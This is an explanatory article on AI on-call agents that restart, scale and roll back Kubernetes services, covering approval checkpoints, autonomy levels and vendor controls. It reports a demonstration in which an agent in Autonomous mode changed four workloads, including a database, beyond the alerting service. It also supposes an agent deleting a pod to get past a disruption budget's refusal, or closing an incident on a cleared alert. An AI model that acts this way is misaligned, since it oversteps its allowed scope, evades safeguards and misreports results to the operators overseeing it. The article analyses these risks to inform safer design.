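# AI on-call agents that restart, scale and roll back services, and the outages they can cause

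## What is an on-call AI agent, and what does it control?

An on-call AI agent is software that receives alerts about a running online service, investigates them, and proposes or carries out actions to restore the service. Developers build it by connecting a large language model to tools for reading logs and measurements and, in some cases, to tools for changing the running system. The agent takes over work that on-call engineers have long done, such as restarting a stalled program, adding copies of a busy one, or returning to an earlier release. Many agents act through Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs and supervises programs across many machines. An on-call agent doesn't have to be a separate product, since the coding agents that engineers already use can also investigate Kubernetes, according to CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026),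 a post from the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project.

An on-call engineer is available day and night to start work on a live service within minutes of an alert. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its guide to site reliability engineering (SRE), gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. SRE is the practice of giving operations work to software engineers, who at Google spend at least half their time on engineering projects, including automation. They set each service an objective, a measurable target for how well it should work. An objective of 99.99% availability allows about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter. If a service fails completely and the engineer takes the full 5 minutes to respond, more than a third of that time is gone before anyone starts to investigate.

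On-call teams restore service first and look for causes later. Mace's *Generic mitigations* (2020), an article for O'Reilly, defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage. Mace's standard examples are a rollback (a return to an earlier release), moving traffic away from a broken copy, and adding a lot of capacity quickly. Their great advantage is that engineers can use them before fully understanding the outage. Google's engineers track time to mitigate, which runs from the start of an incident until service is back, separately from time to repair, which runs until the full fix (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*). On-call engineers therefore deliberately change a live system before they know what is wrong with it, and an on-call agent does the same.

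### The cluster and its controllers

A cluster is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages as one pool. Its worker machines, or nodes, run the programs, and a control plane directs the nodes, according to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is the pod. A pod usually wraps a single container (a program packaged with what it needs to run) and amounts to one copy of a service, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*. Pods are disposable. When a node fails, Kubernetes replaces its pods with new ones on healthy nodes.

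Engineers rarely create pods one at a time. They write a Deployment, an object that states which version of a service should run and in how many copies. A shop's payment service might have a Deployment with release 42 and six copies. Programs called controllers keep changing the cluster until it matches this configuration, so the Deployment doesn't need to list the steps. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns equipment on and off to bring a room closer to the set temperature. If one of the six payment pods dies, a controller has another created. If an engineer changes the release number, the Deployment's controller replaces the old pods with new ones at a controlled rate, as Kubernetes' *Deployments* describes. Controllers run continuously, and a busy cluster may never reach a stable state.

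People and programs make these changes through the orchestration API, the interface for telling a system such as Kubernetes what should be running. An on-call agent therefore mostly controls the stated configuration, and the controllers make the running system match it. The controllers have no way to check whether a configuration is wise, so they will run zero copies of the payment service if the configuration says zero, just as they would run eight.

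A restart or a change of scale must also target the right level, whether service, pod, node or controller, according to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in IT operations. An engineer who deletes a misbehaving payment pod gets a new pod running the same release, because the Deployment still specifies that release.

### One alert, with an engineer on call

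Suppose the shop's checkout alert fires at 3:10 a.m. because too many customers are waiting too long for their payments to go through. The fault, taken from an example by Zhao and colleagues, is in the previous evening's payment release, release 42, which keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while trying to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service then repeats the slow calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further.

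The engineer acknowledges the alert at 3:14 and gathers evidence. The checkout pods look healthy but are waiting for the payment service, whose memory use has climbed steadily since release 42, so the engineer concludes that the release is the probable cause. Restarting the payment service would clear its memory and speed up payments for a while, but the fault would remain. The engineer chooses to roll back to release 41, which would remove the fault, and sends the rollback to the cluster's API server with one command. The controller then starts to replace the pods.

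The server's reply means only that it accepted the request. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete when the service again meets its objective and the queues behind it are in an acceptable state. The engineer therefore watches the graphs until 3:40 before going back to bed.

Those steps form the incident loop: alert, evidence, diagnosis, choice of action, API call and check of the result. If the check fails, the engineer goes back to the evidence. Authors divide the loop differently. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) has eight stages, including approval before the action and a final stage that records the episode to help resolve the next incident faster.

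An engineer woken at 3 a.m. handles this loop less well than usual. Google warns that stress pushes engineers away from deliberate thinking and towards quick, habitual action. It gives the example of an alert that fires for the fourth time in a week, after an outside system caused the first three. The engineer is strongly tempted to assume the same cause again, but that may be wrong.

### The same alert, with an agent

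An on-call AI agent can start investigating an alert without waking anyone. It queries metrics, logs and release records, several at once if its design allows. In the formal description by Zhao and colleagues, the agent ends each turn by deciding whether to make another query, run a test, take an action, escalate to a person, or stop. It revises its list of possible causes as it gets new evidence, and uses that list to make its next decision.

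*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses such an agent as the first responder to production alerts. The agent runs parallel investigations, selects and attempts a mitigation, then waits for a predefined period. It stops if the alert clears; otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation lies outside its safe operating limits, it hands the incident to an engineer along with the history of its investigation.

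A check of that kind could mislead the shop's agent. After restarting the payment pods at 3:12, the agent might see memory fall and the alert clear, and close the incident. But the cache would keep filling, and the alert would return by morning. Whether the agent can tell if it has fixed the problem depends on what it checks and for how long, and a cleared alert is a weaker test than the one Zhao and colleagues propose.

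Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated incident in which a Google engineer responded to an alert by starting an agent from the command line. The agent collected the incident record, searched the logs for anomalies, looked for measurements that moved together, and recommended a restart. The engineer thought the plan looked solid and approved it, but the restart failed. The agent then found that none of the neighbouring jobs were in trouble, which suggested that the fault was in the failing job's own code or configuration rather than in the machines. Once the engineer had directed it to the right folder of source code, the agent took under two minutes to find a logic error in a recent configuration push. It wrote a change to reverse the error, which the engineer also had to approve. This demonstration, by the company that makes the tool, is useful for showing the order of events but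 doesn't measure how often an agent is right.

### How an agent differs from older automation

Software restarted and scaled services long before language models could. A liveness probe is a health check that Kubernetes repeats on a running container. By the defaults in Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, the check runs every 10 seconds, and three failures in a row trigger a restart. An autoscaler is a controller that sets the number of copies from measured load. The standard one runs every 15 seconds by default and uses a formula from Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*:

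$$\text{new copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean the result rounds up to a whole number. If six copies use 90% of their requested processor time and the target is 60%, the autoscaler increases the number of copies to nine. If the ratio is within 0.1 of 1, it doesn't change the number of copies.

An operations script works on the same principle. For example, it might restart the payment service whenever its memory use passes 90%. In both cases, a person anticipated a signal and chose a fixed response to it. On the night of release 42, the script would restart the payment service repeatedly, and the autoscaler would add more copies of the faulty release if the memory shortage kept the processors busy. Neither rule takes into account the most relevant fact, that a new release went out the evening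 before.

An agent can use that fact although nobody wrote a rule for it. According to Zhao and colleagues, a fixed pipeline follows the same path for every incident, while an agent selects its next observation or action based on what it has found so far. This difference doesn't depend on fluent language. The actions may still come from a short list, even though nobody has listed which situation calls for which action. Google's engineers keep a closed set of standard mitigations (moving traffic away, rolling back, restarting, adding capacity), and the agent in the simulated incident chose from it.

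Papapanagiotou and colleagues justify this freedom by arguing that services at Google's scale have grown too complex for fixed rules to cover. But it also makes agents harder to predict. An engineer can read a probe's settings and work out when it will restart a container, but has no such rule to consult for an agent facing a new situation. Eshun and colleagues therefore propose using fixed rules for known failures and agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context.

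Predictable automation can still do damage. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a badly designed liveness probe can cause cascading failures by restarting containers under high load, which leaves the remaining pods with more work. An agent operates in the same cluster as this automation, which reacts to the agent's changes.

### Self-inflicted outages and the place for a checkpoint

The badly designed probe is an example of a self-inflicted outage, which is an outage that the operator's own action, rather than the original fault, causes or worsens. The action may come from an engineer, a script or an agent. For example, when release 42 makes payments slow, an agent might respond by deleting all six payment pods at once. Payments would then be impossible until new pods were ready, and that part of the outage would be self-inflicted. An action that wastes time but does no other harm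 does not count as self-inflicted.

Engineers were causing such outages well before agents existed. Zhao and colleagues cite classic studies of internet services that found operator actions to be a prominent source of outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that an agent's mistake can spread faster than a person's and have a larger blast radius (the set of services and users that an action can harm). Whether an action is safe also depends on what is happening to the service at the time. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of a rollback, which is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration push.

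An agent with read-only access may mislead an engineer, but it cannot delete a pod. An agent with write access can change the system directly, so operators put checkpoints on its write actions. A checkpoint is a step between the agent's decision and its action at which a person or another program can stop the action. In the checkout example, the checkpoint belongs after the agent has chosen the rollback, because until then there is no action to stop, and before the API server accepts the request. Once the server accepts it, the configuration has changed and the controllers will carry it out without waiting for approval.

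The checkpoint before a change can be a person or a program. In the simulated incident, the engineer had to confirm the restart before it ran. Google places a separate program between its first-responder agent and the production systems. The agent submits its plan, and the program tests it against safety rules and passes the request to an engineer if the risk looks high. Eshun and colleagues similarly use a policy rule to decide whether a person must confirm. An agent reviewing its own plan does not count as a checkpoint, however careful the review, and neither does checking the result after the change. Each turn of the loop can produce a new action, so one approval does not cover the whole night.

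Requiring an engineer's approval brings back some of the delay that the agent removed. If the agent has a rollback ready at 3:12 and the engineer answers the phone at 3:14, customers wait two more minutes for a correct rollback, but the engineer can stop a harmful one. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* advises that a riskier mitigation should require a more severe outage to justify it, a rule the company drew from a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016. By that rule, a checkout that is slow in the middle of the night can wait for the engineer more easily than one that has stopped working at noon.

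## How much do today's agents do without asking a person?

On-call agents usually investigate without asking anyone, but ask before they change a running system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires a person to approve each change its agent makes, but Google lets its agent handle minor incidents without approval, and Microsoft lets customers turn off the approval requirement. Most agents in published research only give advice.

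### Google's five levels

Google grades its agents by how much of the incident loop they perform without a person. The scale in the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues has five levels:

| Level | Who investigates? | Who approves the action? | Who carries it out? | Who directs a recovery that takes several steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
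| L2, partial autonomy | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Automation | Automation, in well-defined cases | Automation | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

On the night of release 42, an L1 agent would report the release as the probable cause, and the engineer would type the rollback command. Google's AI Alert tool, which has no write access, does this kind of work. It has about two minutes to gather recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, which it attaches to the alert.

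An L2 agent would prepare the rollback and carry it out once the engineer agreed. An L3 agent would roll back without asking if Google had already cleared it for that kind of incident, and the engineer might only get a notification. If the rollback failed, an L4 agent could also try another mitigation, reverse anything that made matters worse, and keep working on the incident until the service was stable.

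The step from L2 to L3 matters most for outages caused by agents, because from L3 up, nobody sees an action before it takes effect. Google therefore asks for much stronger evidence at this step than at earlier ones. Agents start at L2 and move up only for specific, narrow scenarios, after they have consistently chosen, over a long period, the actions that human experts had confirmed as correct.

An agent can also move to a lower autonomy level. Google uses L2 as a temporary stage while engineers learn to trust the safety checks, and as a fallback when one of those checks fails. The same agent may therefore act alone at 3:12 and need approval at 3:20. Because the level depends on the situation, a single label for a whole product can mislead.

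### How AI Operator decides whether to ask

Google's first-responder agent, AI Operator, investigates an alert along several lines at once. It draws on examples of how experienced engineers handled similar incidents, and it can create sub-agents to look more closely at one part of the problem.

Once the agent has a probable cause, it can consult a catalogue of monitoring signals, instructions for particular mitigations, and worked examples that suggest how to investigate. It uses whatever is available to select a mitigation. Meanwhile, the engineer on call can read its reasoning on a central screen, comment on any step, or point it towards something else.

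For critical operations, AI Operator works at L2, so an engineer must review and accept the mitigation. For minor incidents, it works at L3 and carries out the mitigation without approval, although a separate safety program can still send the request to an engineer. If an alert doesn't clear, the agent makes a second attempt, which resembles part of L4, but Google places it at L2 and L3.

The boundary between the two modes isn't entirely clear, because "critical" describes an operation here and "minor" describes an incident. Restarting one pod, for example, is a small operation even during a serious outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define the boundary, but they eventually want agents to fix routine, predictable incidents on their own, such as a local shortage of capacity or a known type of temporary failure. A checkout failure that keeps customers from paying would presumably still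 need the engineer.

Google has used AI Operator on thousands of incidents, but it doesn't say how many of them ended with a change that no person approved.

### Permissions and run modes in Azure SRE Agent

Google built AI Operator for its own systems. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to customers, who use two settings to control how much it may do. The permission level determines whether the agent can only investigate (Reader) or also make changes (privileged). The run mode determines whether it waits for approval before acting (Review) or acts directly (Autonomous).

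Microsoft considers these settings more important than the wording of the agent's instructions. A customer can write "never touch the database" into the instructions, which may influence the agent but doesn't remove its access to the database. Microsoft recommends starting with Reader access in Review mode, then moving to privileged access in Review mode. It recommends privileged access in Autonomous mode only for narrow types of incident that the customer already trusts the agent to handle.

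A Microsoft demonstration on 10 April 2026 used that last combination on a Kubernetes cluster running a sample online shop. The engineer who set up the demonstration limited one service to five thousandths of a processor core, too little for the program to start before its health check timed out. An alert fired within five minutes, and the agent picked it up.

The agent saw that the container had stopped with exit code 1, whereas one that Kubernetes kills for using too much memory normally stops with code 137. It concluded that the program was failing at startup for lack of processor time. It then checked the rest of the cluster and found three more pods running at 112% to 200% of their processor limits. It changed the processor settings of all four workloads without anyone's approval and confirmed that every affected pod was healthy. The cluster recovered in about eight minutes.

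One failing service had set off the alert, but the agent changed four workloads, including the shop's MongoDB database. The wider repair may well have been right, since all four were short of processor time. In Review mode, a person would have seen the database on the list before the change. In Autonomous mode, only the permissions could have stopped the agent from changing it, and the engineer had deliberately made those broader than the post recommends for production.

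The second half of the demonstration shows a less obvious way for an agent to act without approval. The engineer asked the agent in a chat window to investigate an unhealthy order service, identify the cause and fix it. The agent found that the service had a memory limit of 20 mebibytes, although it normally used about 50. It raised the limit to 128, and the service recovered with no further human involvement. The engineer had asked for a fix before anyone knew what it would be, so the request wasn't approval of the specific change.

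After the first incident, the agent also filed a report on GitHub, a site where developers keep and review code. A coding agent used the report to draft a correction to the shop's configuration files. Without the correction, the next deployment would have brought back the faulty limits. A person had to review the correction before it could take effect, but the live cluster had already been changed without review.

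### What AWS Ops Agent may execute

AWS gave its agent write access late and with more conditions. AWS (2026) announced the general release of DevOps Agent on 31 March 2026. The expanded version, AWS Ops Agent, became generally available in December, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

For most of the time in between, the agent could investigate a customer's AWS systems but not repair them. In its security guidance, AWS told customers to give the agent read-only permissions and to avoid any that would let it modify or delete resources. According to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, a technical guide from that period, the agent also had read-only access to Kubernetes clusters, which customers could limit to part of a cluster.

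That changed on 25 August 2026, when AWS introduced "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but actions that create or modify resources are off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*. To turn these on, a customer has to register a role (a named set of permissions) for the agent's changes and then enable the feature. If the customer only registers the role, the agent still just investigates and lists steps for people to follow, according to Sato's *AWS DevOps Agentの全体構造と設定箇所を図解してみた* (2026).

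The role can be very broad. AWS's ready-made policy for it, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows almost every operation outside the services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. But the agent never has all of those permissions at once. Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026) quotes AWS's explanation that the role sets the maximum permissions. Each time a person approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials only for that operation and the resources it involves. The operation must also be on AWS's list of supported actions. The agent refuses some operations, including deleting resources, even when the role allows them and the person approves.

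The approval comes from an operator, a person on the customer's side who uses the agent's web application. The agent shows the operator the exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and AWS says "nothing runs until you approve". AWS's audit log records which operator approved which action. Since 2 December 2026, operators have also been able to run a longer mitigation plan one stage at a time, stop it partway, or roll back its changes, according to AWS's *Document history*.

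Takayama tested this on two simulated faults three days after AWS released the feature. For the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule, but it couldn't carry it out because that operation wasn't on the supported list. The second fault was a missing network route. This time the agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed the button, and the agent added the route and restored the application.

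Ops Agent therefore works at L2 on Google's scale for every change, but AWS says it starts investigating by itself as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives.

### How an AWS customer can still end up with unapproved changes

AWS's approval rule covers only what Ops Agent executes itself, not what other programs do with its findings. AWS encourages customers to connect the agent to such programs. One AWS post combines it with Kiro CLI, a command-line coding agent, to turn an investigation into a deployed fix without manual work. Customers who build such a chain must decide whether a person has to approve any step.

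Other agents can reach a Kubernetes cluster on AWS without going through Ops Agent. AWS provides a tool server, a program that lets any compatible agent send requests to the cluster. The server is read-only unless the person who starts it adds an option that allows changes, according to Cloud Native Now's *Self-Healing Kubernetes Gets Real—and Risky*. That option sets what Microsoft calls the permission level. Whether the agent asks a person before making changes depends on how the agent is configured.

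AWS gives the example of a pod in a cluster that keeps restarting because it reaches its memory limit. An unattended agent might double the memory and apply the new configuration. This is a good fix when little else is happening, but AWS contrasts it with the same action during a release, when other changes to the service are already under way.

At AWS's conference in December 2026, chief executive Matt Garman said that many businesses still have people supervise their agents and approve each action, which makes the technology less useful, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. Garman was speaking about agents in general, but Ops Agent works this way. AWS proposes to address this with Greenlight, a service that enforces fixed rules from outside the agent. If customers come to trust such rules, AWS will have a commercial reason to ask for fewer approvals.

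Smaller vendors also differ on how much their agents do without asking. ResolveAI's Primary On-call closes the incidents it can, so an engineer might wake up to a report of a finished repair. New Relic's Kubernetes agent investigates the problem but leaves the repair to an engineer, who has to get up to make it.

### Permissions are easier to check than results

Vendors tend to describe what their agents may do and how well they do it on the same page, but the two claims need different evidence. A customer can directly check what an agent may do. Takayama saw the approval request appear, inspected the temporary permissions and watched AWS block an unsupported operation. One trial shows that the controls exist and roughly how they behave, though it can't prove that they always work.

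Claims about results are harder to check. AWS reports that Western Governors University, an online university, resolved a disruption in 28 minutes with the agent, 77% less than an estimated two hours without it. The two hours is an estimate because nobody handled the same disruption without the agent. Here too, the agent helped by finding the cause, so even if the saving is real, a customer can't judge from it how safely the agent would have made the repair.

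Microsoft's figure of zero human interventions confirms only that the agent ran in Autonomous mode, in which it doesn't ask for approval. The number of approvals would have been zero even if the agent had broken the database. The evidence that the repair worked is that the pods became healthy and stayed up, though this was a controlled test with a fault the engineer had planted.

### Why published systems have less authority

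The survey by Zhao and colleagues offers a count that doesn't depend on vendors' descriptions. They examined 22 systems that use language models in IT operations and classified each by the strongest authority it exercised when its developers evaluated it:

| What the system did in its evaluation | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Gave advice, while a person chose and carried out every action | 14 |
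| Chose its own queries and investigated, with read-only access | 6 |
| Changed the system it was operating on | 2 |

RCACopilot is one of the systems that only give advice. It follows a predefined procedure to collect diagnostic data, and a language model then classifies and explains the incident. The two systems with write access could use only a restricted set of tools or operations. One was evaluated in a user study and the other in interactive test environments. Neither was evaluated in a controlled comparison in production, the only kind of study that Zhao and colleagues accept as proof of better outcomes.

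The survey's levels also run from L0 to L4, but they don't match Google's. An L2 system in the survey can only read, whereas an L2 agent at Google makes changes once a person approves them. A reader who compared only the labels would underestimate what Google's agent does.

Commercial products appear to have more authority than this count suggests, partly because of how Zhao and colleagues selected and graded the systems. They left out systems supported only by marketing, and they graded what each system did in its evaluation, not what its design would allow. A product with an Autonomous mode would therefore count as a read-only investigator if its published evaluation tested only its diagnoses. Their search also ended in August 2026, the month AWS first let its agent make changes.

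Researchers also have a practical reason to study diagnosis first. They can give an agent the logs of an old incident and compare its answer with the known cause. The same logs can't show what a different action would have done, because they record only what followed the action engineers took. To test an agent that acts, researchers need a live system they are allowed to break, or a realistic copy of one. A company that runs its own cloud has both, which probably helps explain why Google could let an agent act on minor incidents while most published systems were still giving advice.

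## What happens in the cluster when an agent restarts, scales or rolls back a service?

An agent with write access restarts, scales or rolls back a service by sending short requests to the cluster's API server. Most of these requests change a few fields in the stored configuration, and the controllers then take seconds or minutes to replace pods to match it. The server responds before that work starts, so the agent can't tell from a successful response whether the service will recover.

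An agent can send any request that its permissions allow. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes an agent that turns plain-language instructions into Kubernetes operations, including reading logs, running commands inside a container, and deleting every pod in a namespace (a named section of a cluster). The usual mitigations are deleting a pod, restarting all of a service's pods in turn, changing the number of copies, undoing a rollout, and emptying a node.

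### How a request becomes a running pod

Suppose the agent decides at 3:12 to return the payment service to release 41. According to Kubernetes, the API server processes the request in four stages:

1. **Authentication.** The server works out who sent the request, usually from a certificate or a token. If it can't, it rejects the request with the code 401.
2. **Authorization.** The server checks whether a policy lets that sender perform this action on this object. If no policy does, it answers with the code 403.
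3. **Admission control.** A series of modules inspects the content of the change. Each module can modify the request, and a single rejection stops it. Requests that only read skip this stage.
4. **Validation and storage.** The server checks that the object is well formed and writes it to the cluster's store.

Operators can limit an agent with permissions and fixed rules in the first three stages, but none of the four stages checks whether release 41 works.

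After the server stores the change, the Deployment's controller creates or enlarges a ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a given number of identical pods running. Kubernetes then assigns each new pod to a node, and a program on that node starts the container. Any of these steps can fail after the agent has received a successful reply.

In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, an engineer updating a web server types version 1.161 instead of 1.16.1. The command reports that the Deployment has been updated, but version 1.161 doesn't exist, so the new pod repeatedly tries to download it and never starts. After ten minutes, by default, the controller marks the Deployment as failing to progress. It keeps retrying, but a person or another program has to restore the earlier version.

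An agent that treats the first reply as proof of success would close this incident while the rollout was still stuck. It could use a command that follows the rollout and returns an error if the deadline passes. Even a completed rollout shows only that the new pods replaced the old ones and became available. If those pods fail later, Kubernetes still reports the rollout as complete and records the pods' availability separately.

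### Deleting a pod

Kubernetes has no command for restarting a pod, as CNCF's *A guide to restarting pods in Kubernetes using kubectl* (2025) points out. To get a fresh copy, an engineer or agent can delete the pod with kubectl, the standard command-line program for controlling a cluster, and let the pod's controller create another.

When a pod is deleted, the API server first marks it with a deletion time and a grace period, according to Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction*. The node then signals the program to shut down, while the control plane removes the pod from the list of those that can receive traffic. If the program is still running when the grace period ends, the node kills it. Finally, the API server removes the pod's record.

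The controller creates the replacement pod immediately, even while the old one is still shutting down. A replacement payment pod starts with empty memory but has the same memory leak.

The agent can't recover anything the old pod held only in memory. That includes requests that didn't finish within the grace period and cached data that the new pod has to load again. It may also include the best evidence of what filled the memory. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that an action changes the evidence available for later decisions. An agent that deletes a pod before examining it may therefore make the problem harder to diagnose.

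The Deployment doesn't limit how many of its pods an agent can delete at once, even if that leaves the service with no working copy.

### Restarting all the pods in turn

A rolling restart replaces every pod gradually. Kubectl triggers one by writing the current time into the Deployment's Pod template, the part of the configuration that describes each pod. *Rollout Restart Kubernetes Deployment from Java using YAKC*, on Marc Nuri's blog, quotes the kubectl source code that does this. Any change to the template triggers a rolling update, so the controller replaces all the pods even though the new ones differ only in that timestamp.

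Two settings limit how fast the controller works. One is the number of copies that may be unavailable during the update, and the other is the surge, the number of extra pods that may exist above the stated count. Both default to 25%. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* explains that the controller rounds the first down and the second up. Suppose the shop has raised the payment service from six copies to ten for a sale:

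$$\text{unavailable} = \lfloor 0.25 \times 10 \rfloor = 2 \qquad \text{surge} = \lceil 0.25 \times 10 \rceil = 3$$

At least 8 pods therefore stay available, and at most 13 exist. With three pods, the limits would be zero unavailable and one extra, so the controller would have to add a working pod before removing an old one.

These limits also reduce the damage from a bad release. In another Kubernetes example with the same numbers, an engineer updates ten pods to an image (a packaged version of the program) that the cluster can't find. The rollout stops with eight old pods still serving and five new ones that can't start, 13 in all. The service loses a fifth of its capacity, whereas an agent that deleted all ten pods would have left it with none.

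The protection works only when the new pods fail before the controller counts them as available. By default, it counts a pod as available as soon as the pod passes its readiness check. Release 42 passes that check and runs out of memory hours later, so the rolling update would replace all ten copies without stopping.

The number of running pods can also exceed the upper limit of 13, because the controller doesn't count pods that are shutting down. Old payment pods that take a long time to finish keep using memory and processor time alongside the new ones. *KEP-5882*, a proposal from Kubernetes developers, would let a Deployment wait for old pods to terminate before creating replacements.

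A Deployment can also use the Recreate strategy, in which the controller removes all the old pods before it creates any new ones. The same restart command then takes the whole service down, so an agent needs to check a Deployment's strategy before restarting it.

A restart can also put a forgotten change into effect. Services often keep settings such as a database address in a ConfigMap, an object separate from the Deployment. Programs that read these settings as environment variables need a restart to pick up a change, according to CNCF's *A production internals guide verified against Kubernetes 1.35 GA* (2026). Suppose an engineer enters a wrong database address at noon and doesn't restart the payment pods. The pods keep using the old address until the agent restarts them at 3:12, and then each new pod starts with the wrong one. If the readiness check doesn't test the database connection,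 the restart will continue until all ten copies have been replaced.

### Changing the number of copies

Scaling changes the replica count in the Deployment, and the controller adds or removes pods to match. The limits on rolling updates don't apply. If an agent changes the count from ten to one, the controller removes nine pods without keeping eight available, as it would by default during a rolling update.

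New copies run whatever release the Deployment specifies. Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, tested how this affects incidents caused by a bad release by putting faulty images into a sample social network on a four-node cluster. In five runs the fault used up processor time, and in five it only slowed responses. Their controller chose a rollback in all ten runs, while the standard Kubernetes autoscaler either added copies of the faulty image or did nothing. The test was small and the researchers planted the faults, but the autoscaler's result follows directly from how scaling works, since changing the number of copies doesn't change the release they run.

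Scaling a service during a rollout can add pods to both the old and new versions. In the Kubernetes example of the missing image, an autoscaler raises the count from 10 to 15 while the rollout is stuck. The controller divides the five extra pods in proportion to the size of the two groups. Three go to the old version and work, while the two that go to the new version can't start.

Extra copies also need memory and processor time, and the new pods wait if no node has enough of both free. If they fit, they may land on nodes that are already overloaded and slow down other programs there, as Habibi and Leon-Garcia warn.

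An agent can easily reverse a scaling change if it recorded the previous number of copies. The Deployment's revision history won't help, because Kubernetes creates a revision only when the Pod template changes. If an agent scales a service from ten copies to twenty and then undoes the latest rollout, the service still has twenty copies, now running an older release. Habibi and Leon-Garcia's controller avoids this problem by saving the relevant state before it makes a change.

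### Undoing a rollout

To undo a rollout, the agent tells Kubernetes to restore the Pod template from an earlier revision. The controller then performs another rolling update under the same limits. Rolling back ten copies therefore takes time, and customers may reach either release during the rollback. If a faulty rollout is still in progress, the controller stops it and starts the rollback immediately.

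To roll back a service, Kubernetes finds the earlier template in the ReplicaSets left over from past rollouts. It keeps ten of these by default. An operator can set the limit to zero to save space, but then there is nothing to roll back to.

A rolling restart changes the template, so it also adds a revision to this history. Suppose the agent restarts release 42 at 3:12, sees no lasting improvement, and then undoes the latest rollout. The previous revision is release 42 without the timestamp, so the cluster replaces every pod with another copy of release 42. To reach release 41, the agent has to look up its revision number and request it explicitly. Ten restarts during the night would push release 41 out of the history the cluster keeps by default.

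An agent also can't roll back a Deployment while its rollouts are paused. Engineers sometimes pause rollouts to combine several changes into one update. The agent would have to resume the rollouts first, which would start deploying those waiting changes.

### Draining a node

When a machine is faulty, an agent can drain its node, which closes the node to new pods and removes existing ones so that their controllers create replacements elsewhere. Google's engineers also use "drain" to mean removing a whole location from the load balancer, the system that distributes traffic. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat that action as potentially low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. The risk of draining a Kubernetes node similarly depends on spare capacity.

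A drain normally evicts pods instead of deleting them directly. An eviction is a deletion that the API server first checks against a PodDisruptionBudget, a rule that says how many of an application's pods must stay available, or how many may be down at once. The server can give three main answers:

- 200: it allows the eviction and deletes the pod.
- 429: the budget doesn't allow the eviction now, though it may later. The server can also send this code when it receives too many requests.
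- 500: the configuration is wrong, for example because two budgets cover the same pod.

If the pod has no disruption budget, the API server always allows the eviction. An agent that drains a node using evictions can therefore still remove every copy of a service if they all run on that node.

Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes a service with one pod on each of three nodes. Its disruption budget requires two pods to be available. An administrator drains the first node, and the service's controller creates a replacement pod on another. If the administrator immediately tries to drain a second node, the command waits because only two pods are available until the replacement is ready. The second drain can then evict one pod, but no node has room for that pod's replacement. The drain stops again until the administrator adds a node.

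The same budget still applies when several drains run at once, according to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*. After a drain, the agent can reopen the node to new pods with the `uncordon` command, but this doesn't bring back the pods that moved. A drain also permanently deletes any temporary files those pods kept on the node, though kubectl requires an explicit option to do this.

### What a disruption budget doesn't restrain

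A PodDisruptionBudget restricts only evictions, so it doesn't guarantee that enough pods will stay up. An agent can delete pods directly, delete the whole Deployment or scale it down without any check against the budget. Rolling updates follow the Deployment's own limits instead. A budget also can't prevent a machine from failing.

Some of these disruptions still count against the budget. Suppose the payment service has ten pods and a budget that requires eight to be available. If a rolling restart has made two pods unavailable, the server will block the eviction of a third during a drain. It won't prevent the agent from deleting that third pod by name.

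Whether a restart respects the budget therefore depends on how it is done. Argo Rollouts, an add-on that replaces the standard Deployment controller, respects the budget because it restarts pods by evicting them, according to its *Restarting Rollout Pods*. The standard restart command ignores the budget. An agent that learned on a cluster with Argo Rollouts that restarts respect budgets would be wrong on a cluster that uses the standard command.

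Budgets can also block a repair. By default, Kubernetes may refuse to evict an application's unhealthy pods until the application is healthy again, which may never happen if the node is causing the trouble. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a setting that always allows unhealthy pods to be evicted. If an eviction stays stuck, it advises stopping the automated operation and investigating, or waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly. Kubectl also has an option that makes a drain delete pods without checking the budget, which Kubernetes' *kubectl drain* marks "use with caution".

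An agent that receives the code 429 could follow either piece of advice. If its task is to empty the node, deleting the pod may look like the obvious next step because it lets the drain continue. But the deletion could take the service below its minimum if the refusal was the only thing still preventing that.

*KEP-4563*, another proposal from Kubernetes developers, describes how programs that drain nodes evict pods without regard to what the application is doing. The pod disruption budget is the only standard protection the application's owner has. The proposal would add a way for applications and controllers to coordinate an eviction.

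### When another program overwrites the agent's change

An agent is rarely the only program changing a Deployment. The autoscaler may control the number of copies, and a deployment tool may control everything else. Each will overwrite the agent's changes to the settings it controls with its own values, even if the agent's were correct.

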